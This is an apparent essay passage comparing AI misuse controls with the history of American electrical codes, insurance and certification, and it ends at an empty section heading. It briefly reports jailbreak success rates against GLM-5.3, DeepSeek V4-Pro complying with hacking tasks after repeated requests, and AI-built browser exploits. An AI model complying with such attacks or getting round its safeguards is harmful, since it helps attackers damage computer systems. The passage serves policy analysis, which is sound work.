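# Where safety controls should sit if AI capability spreads widely

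## What is being asked, and how fast AI capability spreads

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them, and most people use them as hosted models, which run on computers under an operator's control and receive users' requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months.

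Much of today's AI safety practice depends on developers hosting their own models, which lets them watch for misuse, block it and withdraw a model if necessary. A dangerous capability that a few firms control today may soon run on machines that nobody supervises. The question is which controls would still work then. Some proposals place controls with the developers who train models. Others place them with the organisations that deploy models, with certifiers and insurers, or at the possible targets of AI-assisted attacks, such as computer networks. Those who favour control near the point of use often cite electricity. Societies contained its dangers in buildings largely through wiring codes, product certification, insurance and rules for installers.

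Computer security offers a recent case. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described the same kind of ability in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with weights that anyone could download. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but there is also outside evidence of the model's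 ability. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing per attack.

### Who can see and stop what

The chain from a computer chip to a harm done with AI involves seven parties, though one company often fills several of these roles. What each party can do depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

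| Party | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Knows its large customers and can refuse a sale; does not see what the chips compute | The same, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one |
| Developer (trains the model) | Can filter requests and answers, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, if it also runs the service | Can test the model, train it to refuse, or decline to publish it; after publication, sees and stops nothing on other people's machines |
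| Host (runs the model for others) | Can monitor accounts and close them | Can do so for its own customers; someone who runs the model privately has no host |
| Integrator (connects the model to data and tools) | Chooses which data, tools and permissions the model gets | The same, and can also alter the model |
| Deployer (puts the system to use) | Sets the purpose, watches the results, can switch the system off | The same, but has to supply the safeguards that a host would have run |
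| User | Sees its own requests and answers; can lose its account | Has no account to lose when running the model privately |
| Target | Sees an attack when it arrives; can repair flaws, block and recover | The same |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains why developers lose so much control when they publish a model's weights. Monitoring, automatic filters and bans all require control over access to the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, but someone who holds the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after they asked again a few times. Open weights also have legitimate benefits. A hospital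 or a bank can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear.

The two columns grow more alike further down the table, which is the main attraction of controls near the point of use. A bank that connects a model to its payment system has the same choices about permissions and supervision wherever the model came from. But a criminal who downloads a model is integrator, deployer and user at once, and will not enforce rules against themselves. Then only the chip maker, the developer before publication and the target can apply controls, plus a host if the criminal rents computers.

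A company can sell access to a model and also release its weights for download. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, for $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Z.ai also publishes the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. It can close a customer's account for the service, but it can't cut off use of downloaded copies.

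### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether controls at the top of the chain can last depends on what they target. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model takes ever more chips and money, so a frontier target stays confined to a few large, visible projects. But once someone has reached a given level of performance, reproducing it rapidly gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a capability that once required a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

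Toner illustrates this by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics processors (GPUs) in a basement, but they can plausibly limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training may require. Toner still sees value in delay because it gives people time to build defences. She calls this time an adaptation buffer.

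Her argument concerns the cost of reproducing a capability, and the price of using one shows a similar divergence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, has fallen. It calculates that cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest market price for them. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The rate varied widely with the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. When the researchers looked only at open-weight models, to remove the effects of competition, and allowed for cheaper hardware, the yearly fall was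 about threefold, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Over the same period, while the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running the benchmarks on the newest models stayed flat or rose, because those models were larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. The evidence for falling prices is thinnest in software engineering, the tested skill closest to hacking, where the 21 price observations are consistent with no decline at all. If attacks like the one on Firefox did follow the general trend, one that costs $1,000 in computing would cost $100 to $200 within a year.

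### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the time between the two. The estimates range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from which tests researchers choose, which date they count from, and how close two scores must be to qualify as equal.

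AISI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by their release dates, and tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, a subset of its full 96 that allows comparison with older models. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model just under seven months older. AISI therefore published a range of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.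 It considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on few such simulations, none of which had active defenders.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general AI ability. In May 2026 it used this index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day of the year so far, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the most recent one that was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard was lenient, since the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the average rose to six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier gains 14 points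 a year, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). They add that some scores come from only a few tests. The 6-to-7-month lag looks longer than AISI's July range because the two teams counted from different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October. Counted from August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the same scores give a lag of about four to five months, well inside AISI's range.

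In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives one model's lag behind closed models both at its release and on a later date. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before that date. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then drops. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Two other estimates fall between Raschka's figures for Kimi and Epoch AI's higher ones. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. The Decoder reports a lag of 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research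 study of offensive hacking.

The choice of tests makes a larger difference than any of this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Some of the private figures may be too high, because a few closed developers had partial access to the questions and outside hosts sometimes run open-weight models badly. Even so, the public benchmarks probably understate the lag. A lag of 4 to 7 months is a reasonable summary for public tests and AISI's cyber tasks, but the lag in ordinary work may well be longer.

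The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was shrinking. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months for early 2026, and in the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag has grown since January 2025.

These numbers describe the past. They don't predict when today's best model will have a downloadable equal, partly because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. In October, six months after its announcement, Mythos Preview still scored 165 on the cyber index to GLM-5.3's 160, while the newest closed models had reached 171. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but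 still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. So the five months between Anthropic's two announcements measure how long a kind of ability took to become downloadable, and Mythos Preview's full level of ability took longer.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

People need suitable hardware to run a model even after its weights are published. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no later one for consumer hardware.

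The leading open-weight models are much larger than the ones in Epoch AI's consumer comparison. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, while the models in that comparison had about 33 billion at most. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Ergo would need about 550 GB of memory, or about 17 gaming cards with 32 GB each. A company or a well-funded criminal group can buy that much hardware. Most individuals would have to rent it from a host who could notice misuse, or settle for an older level of capability at home.

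Renting a model is cheap. AISI estimated that one full run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for older closed models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and actual computing costs may differ.

### What the figures leave out

Most of the estimates compare publicly available models. Developers do not always release their strongest models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer than the published figure, by an amount outsiders cannot measure. Tuning models to benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter than it is.

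Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list ways to make a system more capable without changing the underlying model. One is to use more computing power on each answer. They cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models when researchers had it generate many attempts and combine them. A second is to build a scaffold, which is software around the model that supplies tools, splits up the work and checks the results. A third is to add something rare, such as classified data on software flaws. Scaffolds take expertise to design, but anyone can copy a published design.

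The effect can exceed the lag. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder reports, raising a closed model's budget from two million tokens to ten million let it manage hacking tasks that take humans 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. The study also found that this task length was doubling about every 5.7 months, so the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A developer that tests a model before publication therefore measures what it can do with the tools and budgets available then, but downloaded copies can keep improving.

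### Whether the spread will continue

Wide access to near-frontier capability is an assumption, and the record so far does not guarantee it. A small number of companies decide with each new model whether to publish the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October the weights were widely available. If Z.ai had kept to its first plan, GLM-5.3 would have remained a hosted model, and the measured cyber lag would have been longer. Other developers might withhold their weights for commercial reasons or because a government restricts publication. The cost of running the newest models may also keep the best of them out of most people's reach.

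Such a change would apply only to models not yet published. Anyone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep running it.

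## How electrical fire and shock were controlled in buildings

Electric light began to enter American buildings around 1880, bringing the risk of fire and shock. A current heats the wire that carries it, so a wire that is too thin for its load, or that touches metal or another wire, can set a building on fire. Current that passes through a person can kill. The companies that sold electric light had no public rules to follow at first. Fire insurers, who paid for the buildings that burned, wrote the first American rules.

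### The insurers' rules of 1881

In May 1881 Thomas Edison's company was preparing to light part of lower Manhattan. On 6 May he wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that the system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire" (quoted in *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*). But eleven days earlier Francis Robbins Upton had written to him that a short circuit had set fire to the insulation of a motor that drove pumps. Tubes in 18 pumps broke, and mercury flooded 150 lamps. The New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires*, published the day before Edison's letter, described an accident that had worried insurance men.

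The same textbook reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Earley, who was secretary of the national electrical code's committee for 30 years, writes in *125 and Counting* (2021) that the Factory Mutual companies, a group of New England insurers, found electrical fires in 23 of 65 mills. This is probably the original form of the number. The Factory Mutuals insured a great deal of industrial property, so the 65 were probably just the mills that had electric light.

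Insurers knew little about electric lighting and had to learn from the people selling it. In November 1881 Edward Payne wrote to Edison on a California insurance company's notepaper, asking for information because he was about to lecture other underwriters on the hazards of electric lighting and knew nothing about the subject. Edison's staff were keen to teach, and when officials and scientists came to examine the Edison company's wiring after a fire that August, Charles Batchelor wrote to Sherburne Blake Eaton that he had held a covered wire in a flame to show them that the insulation would not burn.

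According to an Edison biography that Sciensity (2013) reposted, the New York insurers' experts also worked out their rules with help from Edison and other lighting companies. The biography dates the rules' adoption to 12 January 1882. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* carries an earlier date, 19 October 1881, and describes the standard as open to additions, so the January date may belong to a later version. The October text has five rules:

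1. Use wires with 50% more conductivity than the lights are calculated to need.
2. Insulate the wires thoroughly and give them a double coat of an approved material.
3. Fasten them with approved non-conducting supports, where a surveyor can easily inspect them. Keep them at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps (which make light with a continuous spark between carbon rods). Keep all of them 8 inches from other wires and from metal.
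4. Enclose arc lamps in glass globes with closed bottoms, so that sparks and bits of hot carbon cannot fall out. Insulate the metal frames of chandeliers.
5. Where current comes from outside the building, put a shut-off at the point of entry, and turn off the supply when the lights are not in use.

Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission. The application listed the lamps and came with a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate stating how much current the wire could carry.

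The first rule gave a safety margin. A wire produces heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A wire with 50% more conductivity has two-thirds the resistance, so it produces a third less heat at the same current. The rules also required "approved" materials and fastenings, but nobody yet published a list of them, so each inspector had to decide what qualified.

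In Britain a professional body, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, took the lead by issuing rules against fires from electric lighting in 1882. Today's British wiring regulations descend from those rules. The Phoenix, an insurer, had its own rules, and the Board of Trade, a government department, issued another set in 1896.

### Five codes become one

By the mid-1890s the United States had five electrical codes that disagreed on basic points. Two allowed 175 amperes in the thickest standard wire, while a third allowed 218. Manufacturers couldn't design one product for the whole country, and wiremen had no single set of rules to learn.

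An earlier attempt at a single code had partly succeeded. In 1890 power companies and insurers founded a joint bureau, which drafted national rules that many insurers accepted. But the bureau's president, an insurance man, never convened it again, and the insurers went on amending the rules without the electrical companies. So in March 1896 the power companies' trade association called a new meeting in New York, the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules. Its minutes list insurers, telegraph, telephone and street-railway companies, architects, fire engineers, and the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse. The delegates decided that manufacturers could take part in the permanent organisation but not vote on rules.

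Much of the discussion was about how much safety was worth paying for. The engineer Arthur Kennelly, who had measured how wires heat up, explained the dispute over amperes. The lower limit kept a wire within about 10°C of its surroundings, and the higher one within about 14°C. He considered a wire safe from fire if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which was possible up to about 50°C. On a 30°C summer day, that allowed a rise of 20°C. Both limits were therefore safe by his test, but the stricter one required more copper.

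A second argument concerned conduit, the tubing that holds concealed wires. The rules required tubes with an insulating lining. Alfred Stone, who represented the architects, complained that this made concealed wiring almost prohibitively expensive and tied builders to two or three patented products. Several delegates thought plain iron pipe would do, and one cited a large New York building where wires in zinc tubes had given no trouble for 12 years. William Merrill, who represented the insurers' National Board of Fire Underwriters, was not persuaded by old installations that had survived. He knew of two high-voltage wires that had run under the same metal staples for eight years, which he said nobody would call good construction. His statistics showed that current leaking into pipes and other metalwork caused more burn-outs than any other fault. Francis Jones, of the Postal Telegraph Company,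 warned that expensive standards could stagnate the business, as he believed the Board of Trade's had done in London.

The conference left these questions to a committee of seven, which sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, as Earley recounts. Delegates from nine associations then voted unanimously to recommend the result, which appeared as the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* in 1897. The code allowed the disputed wire to carry 210 amperes if it had rubber insulation, which was between the two old limits. The reason for the limit had also changed. The committee worried that heat would slowly spoil the rubber, and did not expect it to catch fire.

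### How a city makes a code law

The National Electrical Code was a private document that bound nobody by itself. Morris Mead, of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity, told the 1896 conference that insurers were strong enough to enforce rules in some places, but that other places needed a city ordinance. Pittsburgh had created an inspection bureau by ordinance, and Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. A private contract could also make the code binding. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* advised mill owners to include a clause in every wiring contract binding the contractor to the latest edition of the code.

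Adoption works much the same way today. A committee publishes a new edition, and then a state or city adopts it, with or without changes. Until then, the old edition remains the law there. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body, has sponsored the code since 1911. Anyone can submit a proposal, and panels of engineers, inspectors, manufacturers, insurers and others decide on it. Earley puts the panels' membership at more than 500, including alternates. The code has grown from 64 pages in the first edition to 901 in the 2020 edition.

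Frequent revision also has a cost. The power companies' president told the 1896 conference that they often had to throw out stock because a rule had changed. The federal Bureau of Standards, in *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918), reported that insurers revised the fire code every two years and that cities adopted the revisions promptly. (The interval is now three years.) The Bureau advised states to adopt its own safety code by administrative order instead of statute, because an agency can amend an order without waiting for the legislature.

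A new edition mostly governs new work. The fire code had no clause requiring owners to rewire old buildings by a set date. Inspectors generally ordered changes to old wiring only when it had become clearly hazardous, and applied the current rules when an owner altered it. This made each revision easier for owners to accept, but a city's buildings took decades to catch up with the code.

### Certification of products

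An inspector can see whether wires are far enough apart, but not whether a switch will overheat after a thousand uses. The Factory Mutuals therefore published a list of approved fittings and revised it every quarter. Owners needed special approval to use anything else. Other insurers needed the same information, and it made little sense for each of them to test every switch and socket.

The answer came out of the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, write that the insurers considered refusing to insure the fair because of its miles of electrical wiring, and hired Merrill, then a young electrical engineer, to inspect it. Two insurers' associations paid for him to open a testing laboratory in 1894. The next year his staff of three ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The laboratory was incorporated in 1901 as Underwriters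 Laboratories (UL), and the National Board of Fire Underwriters became its main backer. By 1916 its annual budget had grown a hundredfold, to $300,000.

To have a product certified, a manufacturer sends samples to the laboratory and pays a fee. The laboratory tests them against a written standard, for example by overloading a switch or applying a high voltage to its insulation. If the samples pass, the laboratory records exactly how the product is built and adds it to a public list. The manufacturer might later switch to thinner metal or cheaper rubber, so the laboratory's inspectors visit the factory without notice, compare what is coming off the line with the record, and take items away for further tests. The manufacturer may put the laboratory's mark on its products only while they continue to comply.

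The mark saves everyone else from repeating the tests, so a wiring inspector who finds it on a socket can accept the socket and concentrate on how the electrician installed it. The code requires approved equipment, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for tests. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923, according to Crawford and Goh. These figures count labelled items, many of them presumably copies of the same few designs, so they show how widely the mark had spread rather than how many designs UL had tested.

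A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees has a reason to please them. UL's early backers wanted bad equipment rejected, because they would have to pay for the fires it caused.

### Inspection, premiums and refusal of cover

Before a fire, an insurer can inspect a building and ask for repairs, charge more for bad wiring, or refuse to insure the building. New York's insurers were inspecting by 1883. That May, Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters to ask for a copy of the form it used when it approved a lighting company's wiring. He also wanted a general endorsement of his fire precautions, which would have helped advertise his company, but a rule prevented the underwriters from giving one. Two days later, in a letter to William A. Anderson, he accepted the refusal but said the rule should be abolished.

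The underwriters also advised the supplier. In June 1883, Edison wrote to Charles Edward Chinnock, passing on a suggestion from the underwriters' secretary that company staff go to every fire in the district, check the company's wires and, if necessary, disconnect the house.

The Factory Mutuals went furthest with inspection. The mill owners who bought the insurance also owned the insurance companies, so every fire they prevented saved them money. Edward Atkinson, who ran one of these companies for 22 years, wanted insurance to stop being "a system of betting that bad risks will not burn" (*The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, 1900). The Factory Mutuals' edition of the code printed a reason next to each rule and began with a short summary for busy mill managers.

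Insurance premiums allow finer distinctions than pass or fail. In 1918 the Bureau of Standards described how casualty insurers, who cover injuries to people, set their rates for electrical equipment. Their inspectors added a charge for each missing safeguard and gave credit for extra protection. As far as the data allowed, the charge matched the danger, so an owner who neglected two rules paid more for the more dangerous violation and had more reason to fix it first. The Bureau thought public inspectors often overlooked these differences in danger and gave some rules too much attention and others too little.

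All of this depends on the owner wanting insurance. An insurer has no power over an owner without it, and may never learn about work that an owner hides.

### Licences, permits and inspectors

Captain William Brophy, of Boston's wire department, told the 1896 conference that he had trouble with men who did cheap, bad work without telling the insurers or the city and then tried to hide it, but never with established electrical firms. Some of these men offered to put back telephone wires that the city had taken down, falsely claimed to have the fire department's permission, collected their money and left.

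Cities responded by licensing electricians, requiring a permit for each job and inspecting the work. A licence allows a named person to install wiring, usually after an examination or a period of supervised work, and the authority can revoke it. A permit covers one job at one address, and inspectors learn about the job from it. They then check the work itself, since even a skilled electrician may cut corners. But an unlicensed electrician who takes out no permit may never be inspected. Departments could also fail to enforce the rules. Western Electric magazine (1905) blamed lax enforcement more than the rules themselves for a deadly Chicago theatre fire, which began with a spark from a stage lamp.

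### From wiring plan to live current

Suppose an owner is building a small shop in an American town that uses all these controls. An electrician or engineer first adds up the expected load and draws a plan. The code's tables give the sizes of the wires and of the fuses or circuit breakers that protect them. A licensed electrician then takes the plan to the town and applies for a permit.

The electrician buys fittings with a testing laboratory's mark and runs the wires while the walls are still open. Before the wires are covered, an inspector carries out a rough-in inspection, which checks for damaged insulation, bad joints and other faults that plaster would hide. The wall stays open until the electrician has repaired any faults the inspector finds. The owner's insurer may also send its own inspector or ask for the city's report.

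The final inspection comes after the electrician has fitted the lights, switches and sockets. In Columbia, Illinois, the ordinance *Chapter 15.32 Electrical Code* gives the inspector 48 hours to come after the installer reports that the work is finished. If the work complies, the inspector issues a certificate authorising one of two named power suppliers to connect the building. Some cities let the supplier attach its line earlier. In Brook Park, Ohio, the ordinance *Final Inspection; Sealed Switch* lets the power company do so through an open switch with a seal on it. Only the electrical inspector or a deputy may break the seal and close the switch for the first time.

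Elsewhere, ordinances make it illegal for a supplier to serve a building that the city has not approved. The inspector does not need to take a careless builder to court, because the building gets no power until the work is corrected. The city also has only a few suppliers to watch, however many wiremen there are. Brophy's rogues could hide a job from the inspector, but they could not get power for a new building without approval.

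It is hard to say when it became usual to withhold current from buildings that lacked approval. Cities adopted the rule one at a time, and no national law imposed it. The New York insurers' approval form of 1883 doesn't show that Edison's company followed this practice. At least one American city had the rule in its ordinances by 1947, and it is common in local codes today.

Refusing to supply power is most effective before a building is first connected. Once the building has current, an owner can add a circuit without a permit, and the power company will probably not notice. The Bureau of Standards observed in 1918 that people frequently tampered with and overloaded interior wiring even where inspection was fairly good. But the company can still disconnect a building that an inspector finds dangerous, even years after the owner bought the wires and switches.

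### Power stations and lines

Public authorities and insurers made rules for power stations and for the lines between them and their customers, as well as for the use of electricity in buildings. People often tell this history as if governments had regulated only the use in buildings.

New York's overhead wires are the best-known case. The state legislature ordered the city's wires underground in 1884, but the companies did little for years. In October 1889 a lineman died among the wires above a busy street, in front of a crowd. The mayor ordered dangerous wires removed, and lighting companies went to court to stop him. They lost in December, and city crews began cutting down wires and poles. Many streets went back to gaslight for part of that winter, but the city still had some electric light because Edison's low-voltage cables were already underground.

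Edison used the moment to attack his competitors in an 1889 article, *Dangers of Electric Lighting*. He wrote that when two of his own underground conductors touched near Wall Street, only 110 volts melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones around it, though he said customers were never in danger. He wanted to ban alternating current, which his competitors sold and he did not. He argued that burying their high-voltage lines would only move the deaths into manholes and houses, but the city continued with burial.

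The National Board of Fire Underwriters' 1897 code also started with rules for power stations. It required a competent person on duty wherever generators were running, a fuse or similar device on each generator's output, and insulation tests at least once a day where no instrument monitored the circuits continuously. Stations had to keep the test results for the inspector. Outdoor wires had to pass at least seven feet above flat roofs, and tramway operators had to be able to cut the current in one section so that firemen could work there.

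Insurers wrote that code mainly to prevent fires. The Bureau of Standards noted in *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915) that the country had no generally accepted construction rules for saving lives. It agreed with the NFPA to write a separate safety code and to remove conflicts between the two codes. The safety code had four parts, covering stations, lines, equipment on customers' premises, and working practices. The Bureau discussed drafts with power companies, workers, insurers and state officials for more than two years before issuing a version for trial use in November 1916.

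Like the fire code, this code became binding only where an authority adopted it. Pennsylvania's labour department put all of it except the part on lines into force in July 1917. Montana's legislature required compliance where new power lines crossed railways or telephone and telegraph wires. Many other states only recommended the code or used it as a reference, and most of those who followed it did so voluntarily. Utility commissions tended to handle stations and lines, while labour commissions handled workplaces and city inspectors handled the wiring inside buildings.

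The Bureau of Standards published accounts of 100 electrical accidents from 1913 that show why indoor rules were not enough. In 14 of them, members of the public or workers outside the electrical trade were hurt or killed inside buildings. Six of the 14 involved known or suspected crossed wires. One woman lost both hands after she reached for a bathroom light, because a 2,300-volt line had touched the wires that served the house. A man died when he tried to use a telephone, and the doctor who came to help died at the same telephone. Good wiring inside the house could not have prevented the fault in the street. The Bureau chose the 100 cases as typical, so they don't show how common each kind of accident was.

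### Limits where current enters the building

Power companies send electricity over long distances at high voltage to waste less of it, and a transformer near the customer reduces the voltage. The 1897 code banned transformers inside buildings other than power stations, unless the inspection department gave special permission. The ban kept high voltage outside, along with the smoke and boiling oil of a burning transformer.

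A transformer has two coils of wire with insulation between them. If the insulation fails, the full voltage of the street wires can reach a lamp indoors. Brophy told the 1896 conference that this had killed one person in Boston and another in nearby Winchester. One remedy is to connect the low-voltage coil to the earth, which gives current from such a fault an easier path than through a person. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies recommended this where they thought it especially necessary.

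The codes also set stricter rules for higher voltages. In 1897 the mildest rules for ordinary indoor wiring applied only up to 300 volts. Some engineers at the conference had asked whether to raise that limit for a new system that ran at 400 volts, but another delegate replied that the switches and fittings on sale weren't good enough. In 1915 the Bureau of Standards set its own threshold at 750 volts. Equipment above that had to be kept in a closed room that only qualified people could enter, or have all its live parts enclosed in earthed metal or otherwise guarded so that nobody could get near them.

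Fuses limit current in a similar way. A fuse contains a metal strip that melts when too much current flows, and it has to melt before the wire behind it gets dangerously hot. A customer can plug in as many appliances as there are sockets, but the fuse will break the circuit if together they draw too much current.

Later codes kept the 1881 rule that each building should have a shut-off, but people disagreed about where to put it. Brophy had removed some of these switches from Boston cellars because firemen couldn't reach them during a fire. The Factory Mutuals wanted mills that bought power from a distant station to have an emergency switch outdoors, where the line entered the yard. They did not think telephoning the station was reliable enough.

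Even with all these limits in place, the current that reached a customer could kill. In one of the Bureau's 14 indoor cases, a man felt around in his dark garage for the lamp. The cord was worn and the floor was wet, and he died when he touched it. The lighting company investigated and found that the voltage could not have been more than 110.

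## The case for control at the developer, the weights and the chips

Some people who want controls on AI developers reject the comparison with electricity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it a useful entry point but think it understates the danger to national security. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the training-data company Scale AI.) They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can kill on a vast scale. Governments try to control enriched uranium at its source, before it reaches anyone who might misuse it.

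The case for doing the same with AI starts with the small number of companies involved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can identify all of these firms, which it could never do for everyone who uses their models.

A developer can also test a model before anyone else has a copy. Rules for deployers and users mostly take effect later, and punishing someone for starting an epidemic cannot undo the deaths. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them, because a downloaded model runs without the developer's involvement. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as "persistent and irreversible".

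### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. They propose three kinds of control, each borrowed from efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The first is compute security, under which governments would treat advanced chips like uranium by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring features that report a chip's location. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the location feature as a manageable engineering problem. They expect more trouble with enforcement, which includes reporting suspicious shipments to allies and verifying that owners have taken old chips out of use. Enforcement is already a political issue in Washington. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about allegations that a company called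 Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of this (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Information security means protecting the weights from theft. Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original. Developers would have to fix flaws in their computer systems and guard against insiders, including employees who might leak a model on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that strict precautions can slow a company's work.

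The last control, which they call AI security, covers safeguards on the models. They compare it to the work of companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for known pathogens. An AI company would likewise check who its customers are, watch for misuse and train its models to refuse harmful requests.

Together these controls would make it harder for a terrorist group to train a dangerous model, steal one or get help from a hosted one. But the group could still download one that someone else has published. A company that guards its weights perfectly achieves much less if a competitor gives away a similarly capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in denying AI capabilities to terrorists, though they list international coordination among the hard problems. The plan depends heavily on that coordination, because a single country with a capable developer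 can undo it by letting that developer publish its model.

### Regulating the company

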